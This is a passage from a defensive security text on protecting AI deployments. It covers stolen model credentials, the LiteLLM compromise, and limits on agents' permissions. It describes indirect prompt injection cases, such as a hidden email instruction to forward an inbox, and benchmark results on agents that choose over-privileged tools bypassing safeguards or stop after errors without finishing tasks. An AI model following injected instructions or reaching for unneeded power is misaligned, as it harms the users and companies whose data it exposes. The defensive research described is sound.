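People who steal model access often sell it. The security company Sysdig named the practice "LLMjacking" in 2024, after seeing attackers take cloud credentials from a web server with a known flaw and test them on AI services. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes a script that could check credentials for ten such services without running a real prompt. On Bedrock, the attackers asked for an answer of -1 tokens, which is an invalid length. An error about the number meant the credential could call the model, while an "access denied" error meant it couldn't.

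The attackers also checked whether the victim logged prompts. Sysdig linked the attack to a program that lets many buyers share a pool of credentials without seeing them. The program rejects AWS keys that have logging turned on, so prompt logging may deter some thieves as well as help investigators.

Brucato's worst case for the victim came to $46,080 a day. It assumed that the attackers used Anthropic's Claude 2 up to the quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in four regions, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens:

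(500,000 / 1,000) × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

Each region accounts for $11,520 of the worst-case cost, so a policy that allowed calls in only one region would have cut that cost by three-quarters. Sysdig later raised its estimate to more than $100,000 a day for some attacks, according to CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate driving costs to over $100,000 day*. By then attackers had also learned to switch on models the victim had never used.

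Those figures are out of date because models and prices have changed, and they were calculations of what a thief could spend. The 2026 reports include actual bills. Unit 42 responded to cases in which thieves used exposed credentials within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. The buyers came through "transfer stations", which resell access to many models at a fraction of the official price. Kirk, who works for the sign-in company Okta, found discounts of 70% to 90% and reports that a software architect received an unexpected bill for $25,000. Some of this cheap access comes from free trials and start-up credits that sellers obtain with fake accounts, so the size of the market doesn't measure the amount of theft.

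Kirk also analysed a collection of stolen data that appeared on Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected computers and contained dozens of working API keys in plain text and thousands of valid session tokens, which keep a person signed in without a password.

Attackers also look for models that need no credential. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, describes a campaign that scanned the internet for AI services without authentication, tested what each could do and resold the access through a marketplace. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports about 35,000 attack sessions in the campaign between December 2025 and January 2026. The support assistant's own inference service would be a target if an engineer left its address open to the internet, because a thief could use the company's accelerators even though the company pays no provider by the token.

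### Two days with a stolen key

Suppose a thief copies the key for the complaint summaries on a Saturday morning and the company notices on Monday. At Brucato's rate, an unlimited key would cost the company 2 × $46,080 = $92,160, while a key with a strict cap of $200 a day would cost 2 × $200 = $400. The larger figure is close to a case cited by Truffle Security, in which a developer on Reddit described $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a Gemini key being stolen.

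The cap saves $91,760, but it also lets the thief shut the summaries down. At Brucato's rate, the thief spends $32 a minute and reaches the cap in about six minutes, after which the provider refuses the company's own requests until the next day. Adding the rate limit of 20,000 tokens a minute cuts the thief's spending to 32 cents a minute.

| Limits on the stolen key | Loss over two days | When the key stops working each day |
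|---|---|---|
| None | $92,160 | Never |
| Rate limit of 20,000 tokens a minute | $922 | Never |
| Cap of $200 a day | $400 | After 6 minutes |
| Both | $400 | After about 10 hours |

The table leaves out the company's own use of the key, which would make the cutoff come sooner. It also assumes that the provider counts spending instantly. If the count runs an hour behind and the key has no rate limit, a thief can spend another $1,920 each day before the cap takes effect. Some providers offer a billing alert instead of a cap, but an alert only sends a message, which may go unread on a Saturday.

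A spending cap doesn't protect stored data. If the company has uploaded customers' complaint letters to the provider, a thief with the right kind of key can list and download them without coming near the $200 cap, because doing so costs little or nothing. The company can protect the letters by deleting uploads once the summaries are finished, or by keeping stored files in a separate project that the summary key can't open.

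A cap also does not prevent other people from using the company's name. Kirk points out that investigators have more trouble tracing an attack to the criminals behind it when they used stolen model access.

### Three ways to hold the credential

The simplest design puts a static API key in each application. The key works until it expires or somebody revokes it, which can take a long time. An example log entry from AWS shows a new Bedrock key with a lifetime of 36,500 days, about a hundred years. AWS's *API keys reference* strongly recommends using such keys only to try out the service.

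In the second design, the application stores no key for the model. It proves its identity to a system that the company already runs and exchanges that proof for a short-lived credential. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* gives a lifetime of one minute to 24 hours, with a default of one hour. A stolen copy of the credential stops working when it expires, but an intruder who controls the application can keep requesting new ones, and whoever controls the company's identity system can request them for any application.

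Shortening a credential's lifetime doesn't narrow its permissions. By default, Anthropic's short-lived credentials give the same access as an API key for the same workspace (a division of a customer's account). A short-term Bedrock key carries the Bedrock permissions of whoever generated it, so an administrator's key could change settings as well as call models. OpenAI lets customers narrow the permissions for each application and excludes administrative rights from its short-lived credentials, according to its *Workload identity federation*. Anthropic allows short-lived credentials for administration, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026), so customers have to keep administrative rights away from applications that only call a model.

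An old static key can also undo the switch to short-lived credentials. If one remains in an application's settings, Anthropic's software uses it and ignores the short-lived credential without reporting an error. The company may believe it has stopped using static keys while every request still carries one. It has to remove the old key from each place that supplies it, check which credential the application uses, and then revoke the key.

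Google's auth keys fall between these two designs. Their service accounts allow finer permissions than the old keys did, but the application still has to store the key. Google notes that requests with these keys don't appear in its usage figures for service accounts. An administrator who deletes accounts that look unused could therefore cut off a working application.

The third design sends every call through a gateway, a server that holds the providers' credentials. Each application gets a separate key that works only at the gateway, so an intruder who steals it can't use it to call a provider directly. The gateway checks which models the application may use and how much it has spent, then forwards the request. A company with thirty applications and four providers can set budgets and replace credentials in one place. Unit 42 recommends a gateway that gives each machine a verified identity,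 and its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells one.

| What the thief takes | What it exposes | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| A static key from one application | The models, features and stored data that the key covers | Until it expires or somebody revokes it |
| A short-lived credential | The same, unless the company has narrowed its permissions | Minutes or hours, or as long as the thief controls the application |
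| One application's gateway key | That application's models and budget at the gateway | Until it expires or somebody revokes it |
| The gateway | Every provider credential it holds, and all prompts and answers that pass through it | Until the company removes the intruder and replaces every credential |

### The LiteLLM compromise

The last row became a practical concern on March 24, 2026, when attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. This open-source software lets programs call models from many providers in the same way, and companies often run it as a gateway. KPMG's *AI's Emerging Threat* reports that it is downloaded more than 95 million times a month.

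The attackers uploaded their versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, which bypassed the project's release pipeline and left its public source code unchanged. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner that the pipeline ran. The scanner had run where it could reach publishing credentials. Attackers had compromised it earlier and reportedly used credentials stolen through it to get into LiteLLM's publishing account.

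The first malicious version, 1.82.7, hid its code in the file that runs the gateway server. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the second added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so installing the package was enough to trigger the theft. The code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, and keys for signing in to other servers. It also collected environment variables, the settings where many programs keep their API keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

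The attackers were discovered because of a bug in their code. The code kept starting copies of itself and crashed the machines it ran on, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026). Without that bug, the theft could have gone on much longer.

LiteLLM's maintainers say the versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. That is hard to reconcile with the timeline in Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, in which the firm FutureSearch discovered the problem only at 11:48. They also tell anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 that day to check which version they received, so it is safer to assume the longer window.

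People who used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image specifies the exact version of every package it installs. Saraf and Balassiano's advice to fix a model's exact revision applies the same precaution. The maintainers told everyone affected to replace every credential on the machine. They also brought in Google's Mandiant security team to investigate, and on March 30 they announced a clean version from a new pipeline with isolated environments.

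The same malicious code would have done less damage on a machine that held one application's key than on a gateway, where it could collect the credentials for every provider and every team. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), from Mozilla.ai, which offers a competing product, warns that "Your LLM gateway is your blast radius." Mozilla.ai lets only its automated pipeline publish to PyPI, so none of its maintainers holds a PyPI credential that a thief could copy.

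There are therefore strong reasons not to keep all the keys in one place, but thirty applications with thirty static keys also give a thief many places to look. A gateway that obtains short-lived credentials holds fewer long-lived secrets that could be stolen, and a company can run separate gateways for teams that handle sensitive data. The support assistant calls one outside model from one server, so a gateway would save little work and add a component to defend.

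A company that runs a gateway should also set spending caps with the providers. A thief who copies a provider's key from the gateway can call the provider directly, bypassing the gateway's own budgets.

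## Limiting what an agent can do on a user's behalf

So far, the support assistant has only sent customers text. Suppose the company now lets the model call tools to look up orders, change delivery addresses and issue refunds. The inference service becomes an agent, and the model decides what to do in the customer database after reading text that strangers may have written.

### The confused deputy

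Norm Hardy named the underlying problem in a 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*. It describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) on a machine that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and users could tell it where to save debugging information. One user gave it the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

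The compiler worked as designed, and the operating system checked its permissions correctly. But the compiler held its own permission for the statistics and the user's permission for the debugging output, and it had no way to specify which one applied to a particular write. Hardy's remedy was for the user to pass the permission along with the file name. A user without permission to write to the billing file then can't direct the debugging output there.

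A sentence in a text that an agent reads can lead it to misuse its access. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email. One task is to summarise recent messages, so the agent reads the inbox, where one message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The model may follow this instruction as well as the user's request. If it does, the message's sender has used the agent's access to forward mail they couldn't open themselves. The user still gets the summary and may notice nothing.

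Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A filter can't reject every instruction in a document, because agents often need to follow some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that, while summarising one issue in a software project, finds that it depends on another and reads that one too. Access control instead limits what the agent can do when the model follows the wrong instruction.

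### One record or 50,000

Suppose a company's customer database holds 50,000 records. In the simplest design, the agent opens the database under its own role, which can read every record, and the company's standing instructions tell the model to look up only the customer it is talking to. A customer who persuades the model to ignore that rule can read other people's records, potentially all 50,000.

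In the alternative design, the customer signs in to the website and the agent receives a token that works only for that customer's record. The service in front of the database rejects requests for any other record, regardless of the model's output, so an attacker who tries the same trick sees only their own orders.

The table compares the two designs for an assistant that handles 300 chats a day, each with a different customer.

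| Attacker | Records exposed under the agent's own role | Records exposed with delegated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A customer who misleads the model in their own chat | 50,000 | 1, their own |
| Someone who hides an instruction in a product review that the agent reads in every chat | 50,000 | Up to 300 a day |
| An intruder who controls the agent's program | 50,000 | Up to 300 a day |

The hidden instruction in the review affects many customers because the agent follows it once in each chat, with a different token each time. At 300 records a day, an attacker would need at least 167 days to collect the whole database, and would also need a way to send the records out.

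The last row depends on who issues the tokens. If the agent can request a token for any customer number, an intruder who controls the agent can request tokens for all 50,000 customers. The issuer must therefore require proof that the customer has signed in.

Delegation also combines permissions differently from the role-passing on AWS, where an engineer gains the permissions of every role she can pass. The agent should have only the permissions that the customer has, that the company allows the agent, and that the task requires:

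E = U ∩ A ∩ T

If the customer may read and cancel orders, the agent may read orders and issue refunds, and the task is to find a parcel, the agent can only read orders.

### Exchanging one token for a narrower one

OAuth, the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons, lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. The program receives a token with one or more *scopes*, each a named permission such as reading a calendar. An extension from 2020, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, lets a program trade one token for another with different limits. In the support assistant, the exchange could work like this:

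1. The customer signs in, and the web server passes the resulting token to the agent.
2. The agent sends the company's token service the customer's token, its own token, and the name of the service and scope it needs.
3. The token service checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may do this for this customer.
4. It returns a new token, which the agent uses to call the order service.

The new token might contain these fields:

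```json
{
  "sub": "customer-18204",
  "act": {"sub": "support-assistant"},
  "aud": "order-service",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1796472600
}
```

The first field identifies the customer, and `act` identifies the program acting for them. The other fields limit the token to one service, one operation and a few minutes. The standard also allows tokens without `act`, but then neither the order service nor an investigator reading its log can distinguish the agent from the customer.

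The exchange doesn't by itself confine the agent to one record. The scope lets the holder read orders but doesn't limit whose, so the order service has to take the customer's number from the token and ignore any number that the model supplies. If the service uses the model's number, the agent is a confused deputy again.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues more generally that a service has to know whether the right person authorised this particular action for this task, as well as whether the agent holds a valid credential. Agents that run at night or serve visitors who haven't signed in have no such person, so their service accounts should have access to very little.

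### Searching documents

The company's support staff also use an assistant that searches internal documents. To make searching fast, a program copies every document into an index, so the program needs a role that can read all of them. If the assistant searches the index under that role, any employee can ask about salaries or pending lawsuits and get an answer drawn from files they can't open.

The remedy is again to apply the employee's permissions. Each index entry lists the people and groups who may read the original document, and the search considers only entries that this employee may read. Telling the model not to reveal restricted passages is no substitute, because by then the passages are already in the model's input.

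An assistant returns more documents that the user is allowed to read if it filters by permission before searching rather than after. Suppose an employee may read 3,000 of 20,000 documents, or 15%. If the assistant retrieves the ten best matches and then removes the forbidden ones, an average of 1.5 remain, assuming that readable documents are as likely to match as the others. If it filters first, it returns ten documents that the employee can read.

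The copied permissions also go out of date. If the index updates them every night, an employee who leaves a confidential project at nine in the morning can still search its files until the next update. Checking each result against the current permissions in the original store before it reaches the model prevents this but adds some delay. The index belongs on the access graph as a sensitive store, because anyone who can read it directly bypasses all these checks.

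Permission-aware search doesn't stop prompt injection, because a document that the employee is allowed to read can still contain a hidden instruction, and the assistant will read it with the employee's permissions.

### Five places to narrow access

A delegated token sets an outer limit, and inside it the company can narrow an agent's access in five places.

| Where | Example for the support assistant | What a misled agent can still do |
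|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The refund tool appears only after the warehouse has recorded a return | Misuse any tool it can see |
| Each call | The order service checks the token on every request | Make permitted calls with harmful values |
| Arguments | Refunds only for this order, up to the price paid | Refund this order without good reason |
| Data returned | Delivery status and date, without address or payment details | Reveal the delivery date |
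| Sub-agents | A translation helper receives the text and no tools | Pass on a false translation |

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, limit which tools an agent can see. An agent summarising an email does not need to see the tools for sending or deleting one. Their method reveals a risky tool only when the task requires it and a trusted step, such as the user confirming a recipient, has authorised its use. On their own benchmark, this eliminated calls to high-risk tools that injected text had targeted, and agents still completed the tasks that needed those tools. The protection failed when injected text could forge the authorisation. The record of the warehouse's return must therefore come from the warehouse's system, not from the chat.

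Hiding tools from an agent doesn't limit what it does with the tools it needs. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports that common agent frameworks control which tools an agent has but by default don't authorise each call it makes with them. OAuth scopes have a similar gap, according to *Beyond OAuth* (2026). A scope can let an agent make transfers, but it can't restrict the agent to sending $100 to Bob. A later extension to OAuth can include such values, but each call then needs its own scope, and the user must confirm every step. *Beyond OAuth* instead derives the permitted calls and values from the user's task. In the paper's tests, this method admitted every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call.

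Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task, need a limit on their permissions that the first agent can't raise. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose host program sets this limit for the whole task before the agent has read any files or tool results, so hidden text in a file can't influence it. When the agent delegates work, it proposes permissions for the sub-agent, and these can come only from within the limit.

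### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. The company that runs a tool puts an MCP server in front of it, and any agent with an MCP client can then find and call the tool. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories by February 2026.

The current rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) date from July 28, 2026, and make authorization optional. Servers that an agent reaches over the web should follow the OAuth-based rules if they support authorization. Servers that communicate with it through a local program's standard input and output should take credentials from their environment instead of following those rules. The malicious LiteLLM code searched environment variables, among other places, so the company has to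 protect local servers in some other way.

For servers that follow the rules, each token works at only one server. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, explains that the client must name the intended server when it requests a token, and that a server must reject tokens issued for any other. A dishonest or compromised server therefore can't use a token it receives to call another server.

The protocol also lets an agent start with few permissions and add more as needed, which is called step-up authorization. If a token lacks a required scope, the server refuses the request and names the missing scope, which the client can then request. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that oversees the protocol, says the July version clarified that clients should keep the scopes they requested earlier when they ask for new ones. This spares users from approving the same scopes twice, but it also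 means that an agent's access grows during a long task. An agent that reads orders, then changes an address, then issues a refund ends up with permission for all three, although each step needed only one.

The name can mislead people into thinking someone confirms each risky step. WorkOS describes an agent that deletes a production database with a token whose scope the user approved three hours earlier. The request succeeds because the token is valid. The protocol has no standard way for the server to check whether the user is still present and agrees. The support assistant's order service should therefore enforce its own rule for refunds, such as requiring the user to press a confirmation button on the web page that the model can't press.

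### Salesloft Drift and AgentCore

Long-lived tokens caused one of the largest data thefts of 2025. Companies used Drift, a chat assistant owned by the software company Salesloft, to chat with visitors to their websites. They had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support cases, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

Salesloft's investigation found that attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Google's threat intelligence team said the attackers used the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18 to export data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts, and that more than 700 organisations might be affected. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen material.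 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on August 20.

Each token let the attackers do whatever the customer had allowed Drift to do, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce or mislead a model. One supplier held the tokens of hundreds of companies. Okta said the attackers also tried a token for its account, but that it had restricted the network addresses from which Drift's token would work. A narrower scope would also have helped, because a chat assistant that records new sales enquiries has little need to export years of support cases. But some customers may have wanted it to look up existing accounts.

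In March 2026, the security company BeyondTrust described a different access failure in AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. AgentCore includes a tool in which agents run code they have written. The tool offered a sandbox mode that was supposed to cut the code off from outside networks, but BeyondTrust found that the code could still look up internet domain names, and that an attacker could use those lookups to carry data out. AWS considered this intended behaviour, revised its documentation and recommended a private network for customers who need full isolation.

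How serious this was depended on the code's execution role. If the role could read every storage area, the code could leak all of them, but without storage permissions it could leak only what the agent had given it. A company that attached a broad role because it trusted the sandbox was relying on the sandbox alone to protect its data.

### Setting permissions for each task

If an agent's permissions should match its task, someone or something has to work out which permissions each task needs. Three research systems divide that job differently among language models, users and tool developers.

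Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, gives most of the job to a language model. The model reads the user's request and writes a policy, a list of rules about tools and their arguments. One rule might allow messages to Alice and nobody else. An ordinary program then compares every call with the policy and blocks anything that no rule allows. As the agent learns more, the language model proposes new versions of the policy, and a solver (a program that checks logical conditions exactly) compares the old policy P with the new policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically when

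A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A proposed policy that would allow something new needs approval. An injected instruction may cause the language model to propose a wider policy, but the solver will still detect that it is wider.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the data that tools return. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack messages, travel bookings and office work. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, both ran the agent and wrote the policies, Progent cut the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining successful attacks involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

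These figures assume a careless user who approves every request to widen the policy. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each request to widen it on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it, or slightly fewer with some models. A simpler defence, in which a model chooses which tools to allow before the agent starts, reduced task success more and stopped fewer attacks. It ignores a tool's arguments, so it has to either block the email tool completely or allow messages to anyone.

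Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid using a language model to set permissions. Their system takes the list of tool calls the agent plans to make and calculates which OAuth scopes would cover them at the lowest cost, where a scope's cost is the number of operations it allows. If xᵥ is 1 when the system requests scope v and 0 when it doesn't, the problem is to

minimise Σ cost(v) · xᵥ

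while covering every planned call. Taking the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always achieve this. Suppose scope A allows the first call and five other operations, scope B allows the second call and five different ones, and scope C allows both calls and six others. Requesting A and B grants 12 operations, while C alone grants 8.

The user then approves the scopes once, for the session, or permanently. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use. The system asked for approval on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was, and added 1% to 6% to running time. When they gave language models the same calculation, the commercial models found the smallest set of scopes only 70% to 83% of the time.

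They also applied it to the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025, and found six that requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting email.

Zhu and colleagues measured the size of the permissions, the delay and the number of prompts, but not how many attacks succeed. Their system can't stop an attack that stays within an approved scope. If the user has approved sending email, a hidden instruction can still change the recipient.

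*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) lets users grant an agent access to particular data. A calendar's developer, for example, arranges its contents as a tree of years, months and days, so a user can let an agent read only October 2026. For each call, a function written by the developer lists the data that call needs, and the system allows the call only if the user has granted access to all of it.

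AC4A also limits agents that operate a web browser by hiding the parts of a page they have no permission to see, including buttons they may not press. Someone must describe which parts of each page contain protected data and keep that description current, because anything it misses stays visible. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the system on a game and on a flight booking that involves a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. These case studies show that AC4A can enforce such limits, but they include no attack rate to compare with Progent's.

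When AC4A refuses a request, the agent can ask the user for permission, look for another way, or propose a permission for the user to approve. In a fourth mode, the system grants itself any missing permissions. Sharma and Grossman say this mode isn't secure and is suited to experiments or cases where a log is enough.

### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

An agent with several permitted tools may still pick one that is more powerful than necessary. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built a benchmark called ToolPrivBench to measure this. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are standard tools, which sometimes return a temporary error such as a failed connection. The other three have broader access or bypass a safeguard. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager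 and can either use the personnel system or write directly to the database, which skips the usual checks.

Yang and colleagues measured how often agents used a stronger tool before trying all the standard ones. Across 11 models, the rate ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and six models exceeded 30%. Agents turned to stronger tools more often after errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool first in only 5 scenarios, but chose one after trying one standard tool in 13 and after trying two in 35.

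General safety training didn't stop models from using unnecessarily strong tools. One method made the small model Qwen2.5-7B much better at refusing harmful requests, but its use of such tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at this behavior lowered the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27.0%.

An easier approach is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on eight models and all 544 scenarios. They added a note to each tool's description giving its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tried an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry a failed tool before moving to a stronger one. In every scenario, the first call to each standard tool failed and a second call succeeded.

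The table gives results for the five larger models. The first four columns of figures show how often the agent used a stronger tool too early, and the last shows how often it finished the task without using one.

| Model | No help | Cost shown | Instruction | Both | Finished safely, no help → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% → 30.7% |
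| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

Much of the large improvement in the second column from showing the cost was only a delay. With Qwen3.5-397B, early use of stronger tools fell by 19.3 percentage points, while use after trying all three standard tools rose by 15.1. The benchmark's usual measure doesn't count those later cases, although retrying a standard tool would have worked. The instruction to retry did more to prevent those later cases. A note about response time, which Parkinson and colleagues added as a control, didn't reduce early use for any model.

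Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a stronger tool, but it also finished few tasks. It often tried each standard tool once, reported the errors and stopped. This is safe, but it would not satisfy a customer waiting for an address change.

The notes take little effort to add, provided the company writes them rather than the tool's supplier. But an agent can ignore a note, so if the standard tool is always enough, the company should leave the stronger one out.

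### Tasks whose needs change

The main objection to these limits is that the permissions an agent needs are known only when the user states a task, and they change with the next one. Starting afresh for each request is secure, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, but the agent then loses what it has learned. If it keeps its memory, untrusted text from the first task may influence the permissions it requests for the second.

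Even a fully known task may not have one smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) raises this problem for systems like MiniScope. Suppose one permission lets the support assistant read every customer's delivery date, and another lets it read everything about one customer. Either is enough to find a parcel, but neither contains the other. A system that counts operations can pick one, but the count doesn't show which would do less harm.

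The objection is much weaker for the support assistant than for a general-purpose one. Customers ask the support assistant about orders and returns, so the company can write a fixed policy for each kind of request and send anything unusual to a person. A coding assistant is harder to restrict. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes one with an old-style GitHub token that gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project its user can access. Summarising the open issues in one project requires two read-only tools. The next task, fixing a failed build, requires permission to change code, so a token limited to those two tools would block it.

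They propose that an agent start with a small baseline and borrow more access within limits set by its owner. Each loan expires by itself and uses up a budget that refills over time, so holding unneeded access has a price. Some combinations are forbidden at any price. One rule says that no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate outside. The price rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, by a factor of

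s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the combination that the session already has. With one of the three properties the factor is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the system refuses the third. Returning the access doesn't lower the factor, because the agent may still remember what it read.

Under this rule, the support assistant couldn't issue refunds. It reads customers' messages, which are untrusted, and their order records, which are sensitive, so it already has two of the three properties. The company would have to let a separate program issue the refund after the customer presses a button on the web page. That extra step seems reasonable for refunds, but many useful agents need all three properties.

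Parkinson and colleagues propose the scheme but haven't tested it. The October test gives some reason to doubt it, since models that could see a tool's cost often still used the expensive tool, just later. The budget and the forbidden combinations would still work, because a separate program enforces them.

Expiring loans would also address a weakness in systems that check only one call at a time. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from keeping an agent's access small over its lifetime. An agent can pass every check and still end up with far more access than its current task needs, as can happen when scopes accumulate in MCP.

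Widening an agent's access step by step usually means asking the user for approval, and users tend to agree. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals were probably correct, but people who approve almost everything are unlikely to read each prompt carefully. Fewer prompts would help, and Progent's results suggest this is possible. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy changes widened the agent's access, and the rest needed no approval.

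When Shi and colleagues fixed the policy at the start of those tests, attacks still succeeded much less often than with no protection. But agents completed fewer tasks, and more attacks succeeded, than when the policy could change and the user approved every expansion of access. Updates also narrow access as the agent learns more. For example, once the agent knows the recipient's name, an update can limit messages to that person, while a fixed policy has to leave the recipient open.

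## Separating credentials, machines and networks

Dividing roles limits an intruder only if the components are also separate in practice. A role determines what the cloud platform lets a program do, but it doesn't stop an intruder from reading another program's memory on the same machine, fetching another program's password from a shared store, or connecting to a service that accepts any request from inside the company's network.

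When the support assistant's components have separate roles and all content paths are closed, their total reach is 8 component-store pairs. The table shows the total when the components share something else.

| What the components share | Total reach |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| A secret store that gives every component every secret | 11 |
| One machine for the training job and the inference service | 12 |
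| One machine for all four components | 20 |

An open secret store adds three pairs because the dataset worker, the training job and the release pipeline can all fetch the password to the customer database. The figures for shared machines assume that an intruder who controls one program can take over the whole machine. An open network adds no pairs by itself if every store checks credentials, but it lets an intruder try stolen passwords and send data out.

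### How a program proves what it is

A secret store must identify a program before giving it a password. If the company gives each program a password for the secret store, it has to keep that password somewhere too. Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, notes that engineers sometimes call this first password "credential zero".

Workload identity removes the need for it. A trusted system examines the running program, checks that it matches what the company registered, and gives it a short-lived credential. The large cloud providers offer this for programs on their own platforms. SPIFFE is an open standard for doing the same across several clouds and a company's own machines, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Following the steps in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, the support assistant's inference service would get its identity like this:

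1. An administrator registers the service with a central SPIRE server, giving its name and the properties it must have.
2. A small helper program starts on the machine where the service will run. It sends the server proof of which machine this is, such as an identity document from AWS.
3. The server checks the document with AWS and gives the helper its own identity.
4. The inference service starts and asks the helper for an identity, without presenting a password.
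5. The helper asks the operating system which program is making the request and compares that program's properties with the registered ones.
6. If they match, the helper hands over a credential in the service's name.

The required properties can be specific. In Vega's example, a payments service must run on a certain group of AWS machines, in the right part of the cluster, under the right service account and from one container image (the packaged software a container starts from). An intruder elsewhere on the network can ask for the payments identity but won't meet these conditions. However, somebody has to update the registration whenever the software changes.

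Some databases accept such an identity directly. The company can then delete the database password, so an intruder who opens the secret store won't find it.

SPIRE needs a helper on every machine and a central server that keeps running, because programs can't renew their credentials without it. The server is also an attractive target. Vega warns that an attacker who gets into its database can register their own programs. SPIRE only identifies programs, so the company still has to decide what each one may do. The support assistant runs on a single cloud, where the provider's built-in system would be less work.

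### Tying a token to its recipient and its sender

A program can prove its identity with a token or a certificate. A token is a signed message that the program sends with its request, and anyone who copies it can send it too. A certificate comes with a private key, which the program uses to prove its identity without sending the key. SPIFFE therefore recommends certificates whenever possible. Tokens may be the only option if another server relays requests between the two programs.

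A token can name the one service that should accept it, as the support assistant's delegated token names the order service in its `aud` field. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, requires every token to name its recipient and recommends an alert whenever a token arrives with the wrong recipient or no recipient. Legitimate programs should rarely make that mistake, so the alert is likely to be worth reading.

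Naming the recipient doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen token at the order service itself. To prevent this, the company can tie the token to its sender through *proof of possession*. The token then contains a fingerprint of the sender's public key, and the sender must prove with each request that it holds the matching private key. Without that key, a thief who finds the token in a log file can't use it. An intruder who runs code inside the sending program can still use the private key, though special hardware can prevent them from copying it.

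### A permanent key, a 24-hour token and a 15-minute token

Suppose a thief copies a credential from the training job's machine and leaves. The company notices three days later and immediately revokes it. The table compares three credential lifetimes, assuming that programs renew their tokens halfway through.

| Credential | How long the stolen copy works | Renewals per program per day | Longest token-service outage all programs survive |
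|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent key | 72 hours | None | Any length |
| 24-hour token | 12 to 24 hours | 2 | 12 hours |
| 15-minute token | 7.5 to 15 minutes | 192 | 7.5 minutes |

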